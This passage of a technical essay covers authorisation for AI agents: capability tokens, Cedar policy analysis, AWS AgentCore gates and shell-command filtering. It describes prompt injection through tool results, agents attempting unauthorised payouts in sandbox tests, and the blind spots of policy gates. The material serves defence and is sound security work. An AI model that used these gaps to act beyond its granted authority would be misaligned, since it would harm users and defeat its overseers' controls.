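The token consists of the nonce, the two conditions (Birgisson and colleagues call them *caveats*) and the last code, `s2`. The database recomputes the chain from *K*, compares the result with `s2`, and checks that the request satisfies every caveat. The harness can add a time limit without contacting the database by computing `HMAC(s2, "time < 06:00")` and replacing `s2` with the result. It cannot remove the restriction to `select`, because that would require `s1`, which is not in the token and cannot be worked out from `s2`.

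A caveat can express any condition that the service can check, including "read the orders table but change nothing", which the kernel's own rules could not express. But the database still has to determine whether a query only reads. A caveat can also require fresh proof from a third party, for example that a user is still logged in somewhere else or that an abuse-detection service has approved the request. Birgisson and colleagues acknowledge that the only real advantages of macaroons over older certificate systems are speed and ease of adoption. One disadvantage is that only the service that issued a macaroon can verify it.

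### Leaks, confinement and revocation

For decades, critics complained that capabilities leak, cannot enforce confinement and cannot be revoked. Miller and colleagues replied to each complaint.

In the capability systems people have built, a message can travel only along a capability. This addresses the worry that any holder can leak a capability by copying it to anyone else, because Alice can give Bob access to a file only if she already holds a capability to Bob. Two groups of programs with no path between them can therefore never create one. This guarantee is useful because, for access matrices in general, no algorithm can decide whether a right will ever reach a given program.

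The argument about confinement came from Boebert in 1984. Military rules let a high-clearance program read less secret ("low") memory but forbid it to write there, because it could leak secrets. In Boebert's attack, a low-clearance program has a capability to write to low memory and stores a copy of it there. The high-clearance program reads the capability and can then use it to write secrets into low memory. Miller and colleagues accept that the attack works on the system Boebert described. However, nearly all real capability systems keep capabilities separate from ordinary data, so permission to read data from low memory does not include permission to obtain capabilities from it.

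Revoking a capability requires an intermediary. Alice gives Bob a capability to a forwarder, which passes his requests on to the file. She keeps the ability to switch the forwarder off. When she does, Bob's capability stops working, and so does every copy he has passed on. Redell described this scheme in 1974.

These replies work well for kernels and programming languages that can distinguish capabilities from data, but less well when a capability is a string of bits. Miller and colleagues grant that the confinement and revocation complaints are both true if capabilities are like keys that anyone can copy and pass on, and a macaroon is much like such a key. Birgisson and colleagues offer partial remedies, such as tokens that last only seconds, caveats that tie a token to one network address, and checks with a revocation service. The harness should also keep tokens from the model, as it does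 the database password, because a model can copy any text in its context into its output.

Alice also has to plan for revocation by setting up the forwarder before she hands anything over. Revocation does not undo what has already happened. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent can still have a cached result after losing access to the source, and that a second agent may carry on with delegated work after the first has changed its plan.

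Capabilities have a further limit that Miller and colleagues did not discuss, which is that they do not prevent all confused deputy attacks. Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016) proved this in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, which also gives what they believe is the first formal definition of a program free from such attacks. Capabilities stop an attacker from naming an object that the attacker has no right to use, but a deputy may hold capabilities to several of its own files and choose between them based on something the attacker supplied, even a plain number. Rajani and colleagues found restrictions under which capabilities would prevent every attack, but these make a programming language useless for almost all practical purposes. They propose tracking where each value came from instead, which they proved works under looser restrictions.

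### An agent as a deputy

An agent that holds its user's credentials is in the same position as the compiler in the confused deputy example, except that more people can try to misdirect it, because anyone whose text it reads can try to influence how it uses the user's authority.

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examines whether common agent software addresses this. It audits LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex, and the payment company Stripe's agent toolkit. All three let a developer choose which tools the model can call, which Mellafe Zuvic calls capability gating (a looser use of the word than Hardy's). None of them checks by default whether the values in a call are authorised. If an agent may change the account that receives a merchant's payouts, the software checks that the new account number has the right format and then makes the change.

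How often this matters depends on the model. In a companion test of 27 models, the cheaper ones attempted the unauthorised action in 60 per cent of trials on average, and the flagships in 19 per cent. The attempts took place in a sandbox, where no money could move. Mellafe Zuvic's gate compares each value with a list the operator wrote in advance, and it refused every unauthorised call in two small sets of tests. The operator has to know the permitted values beforehand, which is reasonable for payout accounts but much less so for a coding agent's files.

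In a system with several agents, one can become another's deputy. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to Android, where an app without permission to access the phone's location could get it through the system settings app. Agents make such requests in ordinary natural-language messages, and the receiving agent may have more powerful tools than the sender.

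Capabilities would help, but a language model can use them only indirectly, because it outputs text and cannot hold a file descriptor. It writes a path, an account number or a label such as "repository", and the harness turns that string into access, so the name is again separate from the authority. When a customer's note in the orders table mentions a file, the harness supplies the developer's right to open it. In Hardy's solution, the customer would have had to supply that right along with the name.

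How much protection remains depends on where the harness looks up the string. If it looks in the whole file system, there is none. If it looks in a short table of references granted for this task, like a C-list, then text from a stranger can only steer the model towards objects already in the table. This protection holds however badly the model behaves. But it doesn't prevent the attack that Rajani and colleagues identified, because an agent still chooses among its references based on text. For example, an agent that may email both a customer and the finance department can still send a document to the wrong one.

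### AgentCap

*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) combines capability tokens with a check on where values came from. When the model proposes a tool call, a policy engine decides whether to issue a signed token for it. A separate gateway checks the token just before the tool runs.

The engine issues a token only if seven conditions hold. The agent must not be in the sandbox, and its trust score must be high enough. The tool must be in the catalogue, and the purpose that the model declares must be one the policy lists for that tool. The agent must already hold tokens for any required earlier steps, and the new token must not create a forbidden combination, such as access to sensitive data plus a way to send it out. The last condition is about *argument provenance*. The policy marks certain arguments as sensitive, and the engine refuses a value for one of them if it came only from an untrusted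 source. An agent can pay the person its user named, but not someone who appears only in a document it read. (CaMeL, another defence for agents, uses the word "capabilities" for labels on data values.)

Each token covers one action on one resource, for one agent in one session. In the example bank policy, a payment token lasts 30 seconds and works once. When an agent delegates a token to another agent, it can shorten the token's life or reduce its call budget, but the action and resource stay the same. These tokens are less flexible than macaroons, because an agent that may write to a whole repository cannot delegate write access to just one directory.

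Suresh and Gao tested the system on AgentDojo, with 949 attacked cases, and InjecAgent, with 1,054. Both benchmarks plant hostile instructions in the results of an agent's tools.

| Benchmark and model | Attacks that succeed, without and with AgentCap | User's task done despite attack, without and with | Loss on tasks with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | 73.6% → 74.9% | 3.1 points |
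| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0% | 75.7% → 75.0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% → 8.6% | 74.1% → 62.2% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% → 0% | 73.0% → 65.4% | 5.9 points |

Each check takes a negligible amount of computing time, under 0.2 milliseconds. The main drawback is refused work, up to about one task in nine. Each figure comes from a single run. Suresh and Gao also wrote the AgentDojo policies from the tool descriptions and the benchmark's own list of user tasks, before running the attacks. A company that does not know its users' requests in advance would probably write a worse policy that lets more attacks through or blocks more work.

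The tokens seem to provide only a small part of the protection. In a smaller test, a version that limited only the lifetime and number of calls let eight calls through before the budget ran out, while the full system blocked all three malicious calls. The attacks that still succeeded against GPT-4o also suggest this. Some aimed only to change the agent's written answer, which no gate on tools can stop. The others used an argument the policy had not marked as sensitive, or arrived through a field it had not marked as untrusted.

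The trust score could be a nuisance. Each refusal multiplies it by 0.7, so on the default settings one refusal lowers it from 0.8 to 0.56. The bank policy requires 0.8 for a payment, so by the published formula an honest agent would then need 79 normal results in a row before it could pay anyone.

### The sales agent's references

As a set of granted references, the sales agent's row of the access matrix looks like this:

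```
1  repository    directory /srv/sales-report   read, write, create, delete
2  system        directory /usr                read, execute
3  orders        database token                select from orders, until 06:00
4  registry      connection through a proxy    download packages
```

There is no entry for the credentials or for other hosts. The harness would start the tests with references 1 and 2 only, so test code that tried to contact a stranger's server would have no connection to use. Python normally opens files by their full paths, so someone would have to adapt it to run under Capsicum. Landlock gives similar limits on files without changing the program.

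A developer has to write those four lines and make a choice in each. Reference 1 covers any passwords that developers have left in the repository. Reference 3 covers the column of customers' notes, through which strangers can reach the model. The report only needs regions and amounts, so a caveat listing those two columns would close that route if the developer thought to add it.

The agent may also find that the totals are wrong because the script omits refunds, which are in another table. It now needs a fifth reference that nobody could have known to grant at the start. Ji and colleagues face the same problem. They define privilege escalation as any action beyond the minimum the user's task requires, but they leave that minimum to an "oracle" and acknowledge that it is often unknown in advance. Mellafe Zuvic rejects letting the model choose its own references as circular, because an injection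 that corrupts the call could corrupt the permission too. A policy could automatically grant access to the refunds table to any agent repairing a sales report, if the policy's author had foreseen the case. Otherwise the harness has to stop and ask the developer, who needs to know whether the idea to read the refunds table came from the script or from a customer's note.

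## What can be proved about a policy

Before letting the sales agent read the refunds table, the developer might want to know which other agents could end up with that right. The agent may start helper agents and give them some of its references, and the helpers may pass them on. The developer might also want to check that the edited policy allows nothing new apart from reading refunds. In 1976 three computer scientists proved that no general method can answer the first question. The second can be answered quickly and exactly, but only in policy languages that limit what a policy can express.

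### Whether a right can spread

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, took the access matrix and specified exactly how it may change. In their model, a system has a fixed list of *commands*. Each command checks that certain cells contain certain rights and then carries out a fixed series of steps. A step can enter or delete a right, or create or destroy a subject or an object. Commands contain no loops or branches. In this notation, a rule that lets one agent share a table with another could look like this:

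```
command SHARE_TABLE(giver, receiver, table)
  if   read in (giver, table) and message in (giver, receiver)
  then enter read into (receiver, table)
end
```

The *safety question* is whether any sequence of commands, starting from a particular matrix, could put a given right into a cell that lacked it. Harrison and colleagues call this a leak. Many leaks are harmless, since any useful system lets people share things, so they suggest deleting trusted subjects from the matrix before asking the question. The developer can always share the refunds table, so the useful question is whether the agents could spread the right among themselves.

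No algorithm can answer the safety question for every system. The proof shows that access rights can simulate a Turing machine, a theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a finite table of moves. Each tape cell becomes a subject that owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order. The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the cell's subject holds over itself. The machine's current state becomes another such right, held by the subject whose cell the machine is reading.

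Each entry in the table of moves becomes one or two commands. A command checks for the current state and symbol, replaces the symbol, and moves the state to a neighbouring subject. If the machine runs past the last cell used so far, a command creates a new subject. The right representing the machine's final state therefore leaks if and only if the machine reaches that state. Mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can predict this for every machine.

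Despite the result, it is still possible to prove that some particular systems are safe. Harrison and colleagues compare this to ambiguity in programming language grammars. No algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous, but language designers can still write a grammar and prove that it is unambiguous. Harrison and colleagues also looked for restrictions that would make the safety question decidable, and later researchers found more.

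| Restriction on the commands | Can an algorithm answer the safety question? |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| They never delete or destroy anything | No |
| They never create anything | Yes, but probably in exponential time |
| Each performs only one step | Yes, and efficiently for any fixed set of commands |
| They follow the take-grant rules | Yes, in time proportional to the system's size |

The second row comes from *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*, a set of Purdue University lecture slides. The result in the fourth row holds because any possible leak can be produced with at most *g*(*s* + 1)(*o* + 1) + 1 commands, where *g* is the number of rights, *s* the number of subjects and *o* the number of objects. The sales agent's matrix has four rights, two subjects and eight objects (subjects count as objects too), so the limit is 109. But few real systems qualify, because even creating a file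 usually takes two steps, one to create it and one to record its owner. Tripunitara and Li's *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* later corrected an error in the 1976 proof of how hard this case is when the commands are part of the input.

### The take-grant model

In the same year, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system that an algorithm could check in linear time, according to *Foundational Results*, a chapter of the textbook *Computer Security*. Their *take-grant model* draws the access matrix as a graph, with an arrow from each subject to everything it has rights over. If *x* has the *take* right over *y*, *x* can copy any right that *y* holds. If *x* has the *grant* right over *y*, *x* can give *y* any right that *x* holds. Subjects can also create new nodes and give up rights. The test is possible because designers cannot add their own commands.

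If every node is a subject that can act, a program can obtain a right whenever a chain of *take* and *grant* arrows, pointing in any direction, connects it to a subject that already holds the right. For example, suppose the sales agent can read refunds and has *take* over a helper, but the helper has no rights over the agent. The helper can create a new node as a mailbox, giving itself both *take* and *grant* over it. The agent takes the helper's *grant* right over the mailbox and uses it to give the mailbox the right to read refunds. The helper then takes that right from the mailbox.

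A program can follow all the connections in a graph by visiting each node and arrow once, so the test takes linear time. Files and other passive objects complicate the conditions, but the test remains linear.

The test assumes that every subject along the chain cooperates. That seems pessimistic for programs their owner wrote, but it is reasonable for several agents that might all read the same injected text. The model's main weakness for agents is that its rights are plain labels, which can express that an agent may read a table but not that the permission covers only two columns and expires at 06:00.

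### Policy as code

Most policy engines decide one request at a time, using the current rules and data, and don't try to predict how rights will spread. A *policy-as-code engine* is a separate service or library that evaluates rules kept as versioned, testable source text. The application asks it for a decision before acting. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) explains why this is better than writing the checks into the application, where programmers easily drop a "not" or nest conditions wrongly, auditors have to read the whole program, and a new type of user requires changes in many places.

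Agent gateways have adopted the same engines. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, list three languages for their policies: Rego, Cedar and CEL.

Rego is the language of Open Policy Agent, an open-source engine. It is based on Datalog, a logic programming language in which an author writes facts and rules and the engine derives what follows from them. Rego has no fixed meaning for "allow" or "deny", so authors define their own and decide how conflicting rules combine. Cutler and colleagues call this expressiveness both a blessing and a curse. Later readers may not understand an author's conventions, and small changes to a rule can slow it down unexpectedly.

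They also argue that a tool to analyse Rego would be difficult to build, because no algorithm can decide whether two arbitrary Datalog programs are equivalent. Harrison and colleagues found the same kind of obstacle. The Datalog result applies to the language in general, so it doesn't rule out a useful tool for simple Rego policies.

Cutler and colleagues designed Cedar, a competitor to Rego, mostly while working at Amazon Web Services. In their model of Google Drive's permissions, Cedar's median decision time rose from 4 to 5 microseconds as they added users and files, while Rego's rose from 76 to 676. They acknowledge that Rego would do much better if the application worked out group memberships in advance. Both languages' times are negligible compared with the seconds a language model takes to choose its next tool call, so speed matters little for gating agents. A stronger reason to prefer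 Cedar is that a program can analyse its policies.

### The sales agent's policy in Cedar

A Cedar request has a principal (who is asking), an action, a resource and a *context* that contains further facts. Each rule either permits or forbids, and can have conditions. If the harness treats each tool as an action and puts the tool's arguments in the context, the sales agent's row of the access matrix could look like this:

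```
// 1. read and edit the repository
permit (
  principal == Agent::"sales-report",
  action in [Action::"read_file", Action::"edit_file"],
  resource
) when { context.input.path like "/srv/sales-report/*" };

// 2. run the tests
permit (
  principal == Agent::"sales-report",
  action == Action::"run_tests",
  resource
);

// 3. read the orders table
permit (
  principal == Agent::"sales-report",
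  action == Action::"query_table",
  resource
) when {
  context.input.operation == "select" &&
  context.input.table == "orders"
};

// 4. download packages
permit (
  principal == Agent::"sales-report",
  action == Action::"download_package",
  resource
);

// 5. keep every agent away from credentials in the repository
forbid (
  principal,
  action in [Action::"read_file", Action::"edit_file"],
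  resource
) when { context.input.path like "*/.env" };
```

Cedar denies any request that no rule permits, so the policy doesn't need to mention other tables or hosts. If the agent asks to read `/srv/sales-report/.env`, rules 1 and 5 both match, and Cedar denies the request because a forbid rule always overrides a permit rule. Landlock could not express this exception inside a permitted directory. The order of the rules doesn't matter. Rules have no side effects and no general loops, so every decision finishes.

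Cedar returns only allow or deny. If a harness needs to ask the developer about some calls, its builders have to add that themselves, perhaps with a second policy that picks out the denied calls worth asking about.

If a rule refers to an attribute that doesn't exist, Cedar ignores the rule and decides the request using the others. That is safe for a permit rule, because the request then needs permission from another rule. But if the developer misspelled `path` in rule 5, Cedar would ignore the rule on every request and the agent could read the credentials. Cedar's optional *validator* catches this mistake by comparing the rules with a *schema*, which lists the actions and the attributes of each one.

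### Comparing policies with a solver

An *SMT solver* is a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true, or shows that none exist. Cedar's analyser turns a policy into a formula that is true for exactly the requests that the policy allows:

```
allowed  =  (some permit rule matches)  and not  (some forbid rule matches)
```

To compare two policies, the analyser uses the solver to search for a request that one allows and the other denies. The search also covers the data behind the request, such as who belongs to which group. If the solver finds such a request, it returns it as an example. If it finds none, the two policies agree on every possible request, which testing could never establish. This also avoids the problem of the changing matrix, because the search includes all well-formed data, regardless of which sequence of changes could produce it.

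Suppose the developer extends rule 3 to the refunds table by adding a line at the end:

```
when {
  context.input.operation == "select" &&
  context.input.table == "orders" ||
  context.input.table == "refunds"
};
```

Cedar applies `&&` before `||`, so the condition on the operation now covers only the orders table. With *t* for the table and *o* for the operation, the two versions of the rule are:

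```
old(t, o)  =  (o = select) and (t = orders)
new(t, o)  =  old(t, o) or (t = refunds)
```

If the developer asks only for a difference, the solver could return a `select` on refunds. The developer intended that change and might conclude that the edit was correct. A better query states the requirement and asks for a violation, here a request that satisfies `new(t, o)` where *o* is not `select`. The solver would then return something like a `delete` on refunds. The developer can run the same check as a comparison by adding a rule that forbids every operation except `select` and seeing whether any decision changes.

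Cedar's restrictions ensure that the search always finishes. Groups in Cedar can contain other groups, but never in a circle. The analyser has to state this fact, and stating it about all possible groups would make the problem undecidable. Because Cedar rules have no general loops, each rule can refer to only a limited number of groups and users, and the analyser only has to state the fact about those. Cutler and colleagues proved on paper that their translation misses no differences and reports no false ones, and in 2024 they were working on a machine-checked proof.

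The analyser was tested on three example applications by splitting each rule that listed several actions into one rule per action. Translating and solving took 75.1 milliseconds on average. A new action was also added to the schema, grouped under one of the listed actions. The original rules covered the new action automatically but the split rules did not, and the solver detected the difference. These applications are small, so the timings are weak evidence of how long the analysis would take for a company with thousands of rules.

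Amazon had already used this approach on the policies that control access to AWS. Cutler and colleagues credit Backes and colleagues with the first such analysis. The tool used, Zelkova, translates the policies into formulas to look for misconfigurations. Tools for XACML, an older policy language, could analyse only parts of it.

### Proofs about the engine

An exact analysis is of little use if the engine makes different decisions from the formula. To guard against this, Cedar's developers first wrote a simple version of it in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024, *How We Built Cedar*). This model has 1,673 lines, while the Rust version that customers run has 15,693.

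Cedar's developers proved seven properties of its model. Four concern decisions: a matching forbid rule always wins, Cedar denies by default, every allowed request matches some permit rule, and the order of the rules doesn't affect the decision. The other three are that Cedar can safely skip rules irrelevant to a request, that rules which pass the validator never cause a type error, and that every function finishes. Attempting the proofs exposed four bugs in the validator, one of which could make it run forever.

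The proofs don't cover the Rust code, so the developers use *differential testing* to check it against the proved version. Each day they generate millions of random policies and requests, run them through both versions and look for different results. This and related random tests found 21 more bugs. In one case, the two versions measured the length of a string differently, and the developers removed the feature because they decided it confused people.

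Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that the random tests missed, all since fixed. One was an error in the Rust version of `in`, the operator that checks whether a user belongs to a group. Such a bug could make a correct policy produce a wrong decision, even though every proof about the model still held.

### Rules about earlier events

Cedar keeps no record of earlier requests, so to enforce a rule like "only after the tests pass", it needs the harness to supply that fact with each request. A language that allows rules about history can still support proofs if it limits those rules in other ways. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (Galletta, 2026) presents BPFence, a policy language for the Linux kernel. One of its rules kills a process that reads a private SSH key, connects to the SSH port, and then tries to start another program. Each step is common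 on its own, but the sequence suggests that an intruder is moving to another machine.

BPFence turns each rule into a small state machine, and Galletta proved that the state machine matches the rule. BPFence also rejects rules that the kernel could not enforce, such as a rule to block an event that the kernel reports only after it has happened. These guarantees are stronger than those normally available for a handwritten BPF program, though BPFence can express less than handwritten code can.

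They also assume that the rule's events are attached to the right points in the kernel and that an attacker does not spread the steps over several processes. The second assumption is a problem for agents because a harness normally runs each shell command as a separate process. A rule that tracks each process separately could therefore miss a sequence that an honest agent carries out over several commands.

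### Cedar as a gate for agents

AWS has sold a Cedar-based gate since March 2026 as part of AgentCore, its service for running agents, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). A gateway receives the agent's calls to remote tools and allows only those that the policy permits. The policy is separate from the agent, so security staff can change it without changing the agent's code.

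The service generates the schema from the gateway's list of tools. Each tool becomes an action, and its parameters become attributes. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, a rule can refer to the caller's identity and the tool's input parameters, but to no other facts about the request. (Rules that use a content classifier can also refer to the tool's output.)

Customers can write rules in Cedar or describe them in English. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that a language model translates the description, the validator checks the result against the schema, and the analyser looks for signs of a mistake. In one example, a rule requires a customer to be in both the gold and platinum tiers, so it can never allow anything. Another rule applies to orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100, so it allows everything. The analyser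 can also find a forbid rule that completely cancels a permit rule.

In another example, a rule allows bulk discounts except on limited-edition products. An editor adds a condition so that the exception applies only to orders of more than 200 items. This narrows the exception and so allows more discounts, although the longer rule looks stricter. A discount on an order for 73 limited-edition items would previously have been refused and is now allowed. The analyser reports that the new policy is more permissive for discounts and unchanged for refunds.

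The gateway also hides any tool that the policy would always deny, so the model doesn't try to use it. For emergencies, a code sample from AWS adds one rule that forbids all refunds. Because forbid rules always override permit rules, nobody has to edit the rule that permits refunds, and removing the emergency rule restores the old behaviour.

Customers can try a new rule on real traffic before enforcing it, much as administrators use SELinux's permissive mode. The service counts how many decisions the rule would have changed, as AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes. This trial shows whether a rule would interrupt work that people do now, while the solver covers requests that nobody has made yet.

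Since June 2026, rules can also use the results of classifiers that look for harmful or sensitive content (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy*, 2026). A rule might refuse any message that scores above 0.7 for violence. Cedar compares the score with the threshold the same way every time, but a proof about the rule doesn't establish that the classifier gave the right score.

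### Right decisions from wrong information

A solver can check a policy only against a requirement that somebody has stated. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example in which refunds must be "$500 or less", but the accompanying rule permits only amounts below 500, so Cedar refuses a refund of exactly $500. The analyser's general checks would not catch this, because the rule is neither impossible nor always true, and it doesn't conflict with another rule. The analyser would find the error only if someone wrote the requirement again, correctly, and had it compare the two versions.

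The information in the request can also be wrong. In AWS's full discount rule, the customer's tier comes from a signed login token, so the model cannot change it, but the number of items comes from the model's tool call. AWS notes that Cedar will reject a number outside the permitted range, but it would accept a wrong one inside that range. Another AWS rule blocks refunds more than 90 days after the order date, which is also one of the tool's inputs. The rule works as intended only if the refund tool checks the date against the company's own records.

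For the sales agent, rule 1 relies on a path, so it shares the weakness that Morris saw in AppArmor. Rule 2 is even weaker, because a proof about `run_tests` covers only the decision to start the tests, and no general algorithm can predict what their code will do.

Rule 3 can provide protection because `query_table` takes the table and the operation as separate arguments and builds the query from them. Many database tools instead accept a complete SQL query as a single string. Cedar could compare that string with a wildcard pattern, but it has no SQL parser, so it can't determine which tables the query reads or changes.

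## What the text of a shell command or SQL query reveals about its effects

A gate that receives a complete shell command or SQL query has to work out the effects from the text. A shell command's effects depend on several steps that happen after the gate decides.

### From a shell string to its effects

Suppose the sales agent wants to count the lines in each of the project's data files that mention a certain region:

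```
grep -c "$REGION" data/*.csv > counts.txt
```

The shell first splits the text into words and operators. It finds one command, `grep`, with three arguments and a *redirection*, which sends the command's output to a file. Quotation marks, semicolons and line breaks determine where one word or command ends and the next begins.

The shell next performs *word expansion*, replacing `$REGION` with the variable's value and `data/*.csv` with a list of the files that match at that moment. Greenberg and Blatt (2019), in *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell*, count word expansion among the features that set the shell apart from most programming languages. POSIX, the standard for Unix-like systems, divides it into four stages. The shell first replaces `~`, variables, arithmetic and *command substitutions*, which run another command and insert its output. It then splits the results at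 spaces, replaces file patterns with matching names, and finally removes the quotation marks.

Without the quotation marks in the example, the shell would split a region such as "north west" in two, and `grep` would search for "north" in a file called `west` as well as in the data files. Greenberg and Blatt warn that expansion can easily produce too many or too few arguments. They mention a script from the games platform Steam that wiped hard drives because of a misunderstanding of expansion.

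A gate can't always expand a string in advance, because a command substitution has to run before anyone knows which words it will produce.

The shell then has to find the program. The word `grep` could refer to a shell function or to a file in one of the directories listed in the `PATH` variable, so the same word can start different programs on two machines. Each program then interprets its arguments by its own rules. With the option `-n`, `sort` uses numerical order, `grep` prints line numbers, and `make` prints commands instead of running them. In the example, `grep` only reads, but the command still writes a file, because the shell opens `counts.txt` before `grep` starts.

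Finally, the program may start other programs. `make`, a common build tool, takes its instructions from a project file called a Makefile:

```
report:
	python build_report.py
	cp report.html public/
```

The command `make report` runs both of these lines, although it mentions neither Python nor the `public` directory. The sales agent is allowed to edit the repository, so it can change what the command does by editing the Makefile, while the command's text stays the same.

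Greenberg and Blatt's *Smoosh* is a set of formal rules for how a shell expands and executes a command after parsing it. The rules also run as a working shell, with a parser borrowed from another shell, dash. Smoosh can simulate requests to the operating system, so a user can step through a command without changing any files. Greenberg and Blatt had to choose one interpretation of the POSIX standard, which uses the word "unspecified" 70 times and "undefined" 17 times in the parts that concern the shell. Of the eight shells they tested, Smoosh followed the standard most closely. They also found bugs in four of the others, including the widely used bash, and in the standard itself.

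These disagreements are a problem for a gate with its own shell parser, because the parser is in effect another implementation of the shell and has to agree with the one that will run the command. Even perfect agreement would not help with `make report`, since Smoosh's rules cover how the shell starts `make` but not what `make` does afterwards.

### Prefixes, patterns, syntax trees and language models

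A prefix rule checks only the first words of a command. A rule for `make` covers every target in the Makefile, while a rule for `make report` covers one. Prefix rules work best when the first words determine what the program will do. A rule for `grep` also matches a `grep` command that ends with a redirection, unless the gate checks for redirection separately.

A regular expression can test the whole string, but only as a sequence of characters. It can require a file name to end in `.csv` or to contain no spaces. The shell allows commands to be nested to any depth, and regular expressions in the strict sense cannot match such unlimited nesting.

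A parser handles nesting by producing a syntax tree, which separates the string into commands, arguments and redirections. The gate can then check every command in a pipeline and every file a redirection would write to. But the tree describes the string before expansion, so it contains `$REGION` and `data/*.csv` instead of a region and a list of files.

Jing (2026), in *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know*, tested a gate that works out which file each path refers to, following any links, and bases its decision on where that file is. It marks as undecidable any pipelines, command substitutions and other constructs that it cannot list in advance. Of 65 test scripts, 25 had effects they should not have had when the gate was off, and none did when it was on. The gate blocked none of the harmless scripts.

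The gate still has fairly serious limits. It cannot carry information from one statement to the next, it has no information about effects outside the file system, and its answers depend on which files exist when it runs. To measure the quality of the test cases, Jing introduced 50 errors into the gate, and the tests caught 46. After Jing deleted one test file that looked unrelated, the tests caught 47.

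A language model can use background knowledge to guess that `make report` builds a report, and it may notice that a command is an odd way to do the job. But unless it also reads the project's Makefile, it is guessing from typical projects. *Sema Code* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a model as a second check in its framework for coding agents. The gate immediately allows a command if the first word of every sub-command is on an allowlist. Otherwise, a language model looks for signs of an attack before the gate asks the user. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the model will miss some attacks and that each check adds the delay of a model call.

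### Sudo's rules on arguments

For decades, administrators have written rules about command text for `sudo`, a Unix program that lets specified users run specified commands as another user, usually root. Its rule file is probably the closest older relative of a coding agent's command filter. The file's manual, which Arch Linux publishes online, contains an unusually frank account of how the rules go wrong.

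Sudo joins all of a command's arguments into one string before comparing them with a rule, so a `*` can match spaces and therefore extra arguments. In one of the manual's examples, an administrator wants to let operators read log files whose names start with `messages`. The obvious wildcard rule also lets them add a second file of their choice. The manual recommends a regular expression instead:

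```
%operator ALL = /bin/cat ^/var/log/messages[^[:space:]]*$
```

After `messages`, this rule accepts only characters that are not white space, so there is no room for another file name.

Another example lets a user change any password except root's. On GNU systems, the password program accepts options after the user name, so the wildcard version of the rule allows more than changing passwords. An administrator who understands sudo's syntax perfectly could still miss this, because it depends on how the password program reads its arguments.

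Sudo has supported regular expressions since version 1.9.10. Sudo (2022) recommends them because simple wildcards can easily grant more than intended. The post still expresses a dislike of regular expressions, because it is easy to write one that is hard to debug and that you may not understand the next day.

The manual also advises against rules that allow every command except a few. It calls these restrictions "advisory at best" because they identify a program by its name or location, neither of which determines what the program does.

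Once an allowed program starts, it can run other programs. Many editors, mail programs and text viewers let their users do this, and according to the sudo manual, avoiding all such programs is often unworkable. Sudo can intercept each new program and check it against the same rules, but this breaks some software, and it doesn't cover commands built into the shell or control which files a shell reads or writes. A program might also change its request between the check and the execution. Since version 1.9.12, one form of interception can check again just before the new program runs.

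For anything complicated, the manual suggests processing the arguments in a separate script. For editing, it recommends `sudoedit`, which opens a temporary copy of the file in the user's own editor, without root privileges, and then copies the result back. The rule then has to name only a file, not a command line. A harness's built-in file-editing tool has the same advantage over a shell command.

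### Why no classifier can be exact

A gate could try to follow `make report` further by reading the Makefile and then the Python script it starts. But Python is a general-purpose language, so *Rice's theorem*, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, limits what this analysis can achieve. The theorem applies to any property of a program's behaviour, as opposed to its text, that some programs have and others don't. No algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has such a property.

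The argument for a single effect is short. Suppose a classifier could always tell whether a script will write to a file called `done.txt`. Take any program P that only performs a calculation, and build this script around it:

```
run P
write "finished" to done.txt
```

The script writes the file if and only if P finishes, so the classifier could tell, for every P, whether it finishes. No algorithm can do that, a fact Harrison and colleagues also used in their proof about access rights. The argument also works if the second line deletes a file or opens a network connection.

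Strictly speaking, the theorem applies to machines with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, but far too many to check one by one.

Despite the theorem, a gate can judge many useful commands correctly. It can allow the commands it can prove acceptable and ask for approval of the rest. A gate is *sound* if it never allows a command with a forbidden effect. A gate that refuses everything is also sound, so the difficulty is allowing enough commands to be useful. One way to do this is to accept only a restricted fragment of the shell language, in which every command starts a known program with arguments whose effects are already specified. `grep` can belong to such a fragment, but `make` cannot, because a Makefile can start any program.

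The alternative is to give up soundness and try to make errors rare.

### CARE: scoring a command's risk

*CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tolerates some errors by design. It rewrites a command into a standard form without running it, parses it, and assigns it to one of nine risk classes. Programs outside its list of about 250 go into a tenth category, unknown.

| Class | Base score | Typical members |
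|---|---|---|
| Read only | 0.00 | `ls`, `grep` |
| Local writing | 0.15 | `cp`, `mkdir` |
| Unknown | 0.35 | any program not in the list |
| Network transfer | 0.40 | `curl`, `rsync` |
| Running other code | 0.60 | `bash` |
| Writing to sensitive locations | 0.70 | changes to system configuration |
| Privileges and permissions | 0.75 | `sudo`, `chmod` |
| Persistence | 0.80 | `crontab`, which schedules later commands |
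| Resource abuse | 0.85 | processes that multiply without limit |
| Destruction | 1.00 | `mkfs`, which formats a disk |

CARE combines the class with three other scores:

```
score = 0.3 × class + 0.3 × path + 0.3 × pattern + 0.1 × structure
```

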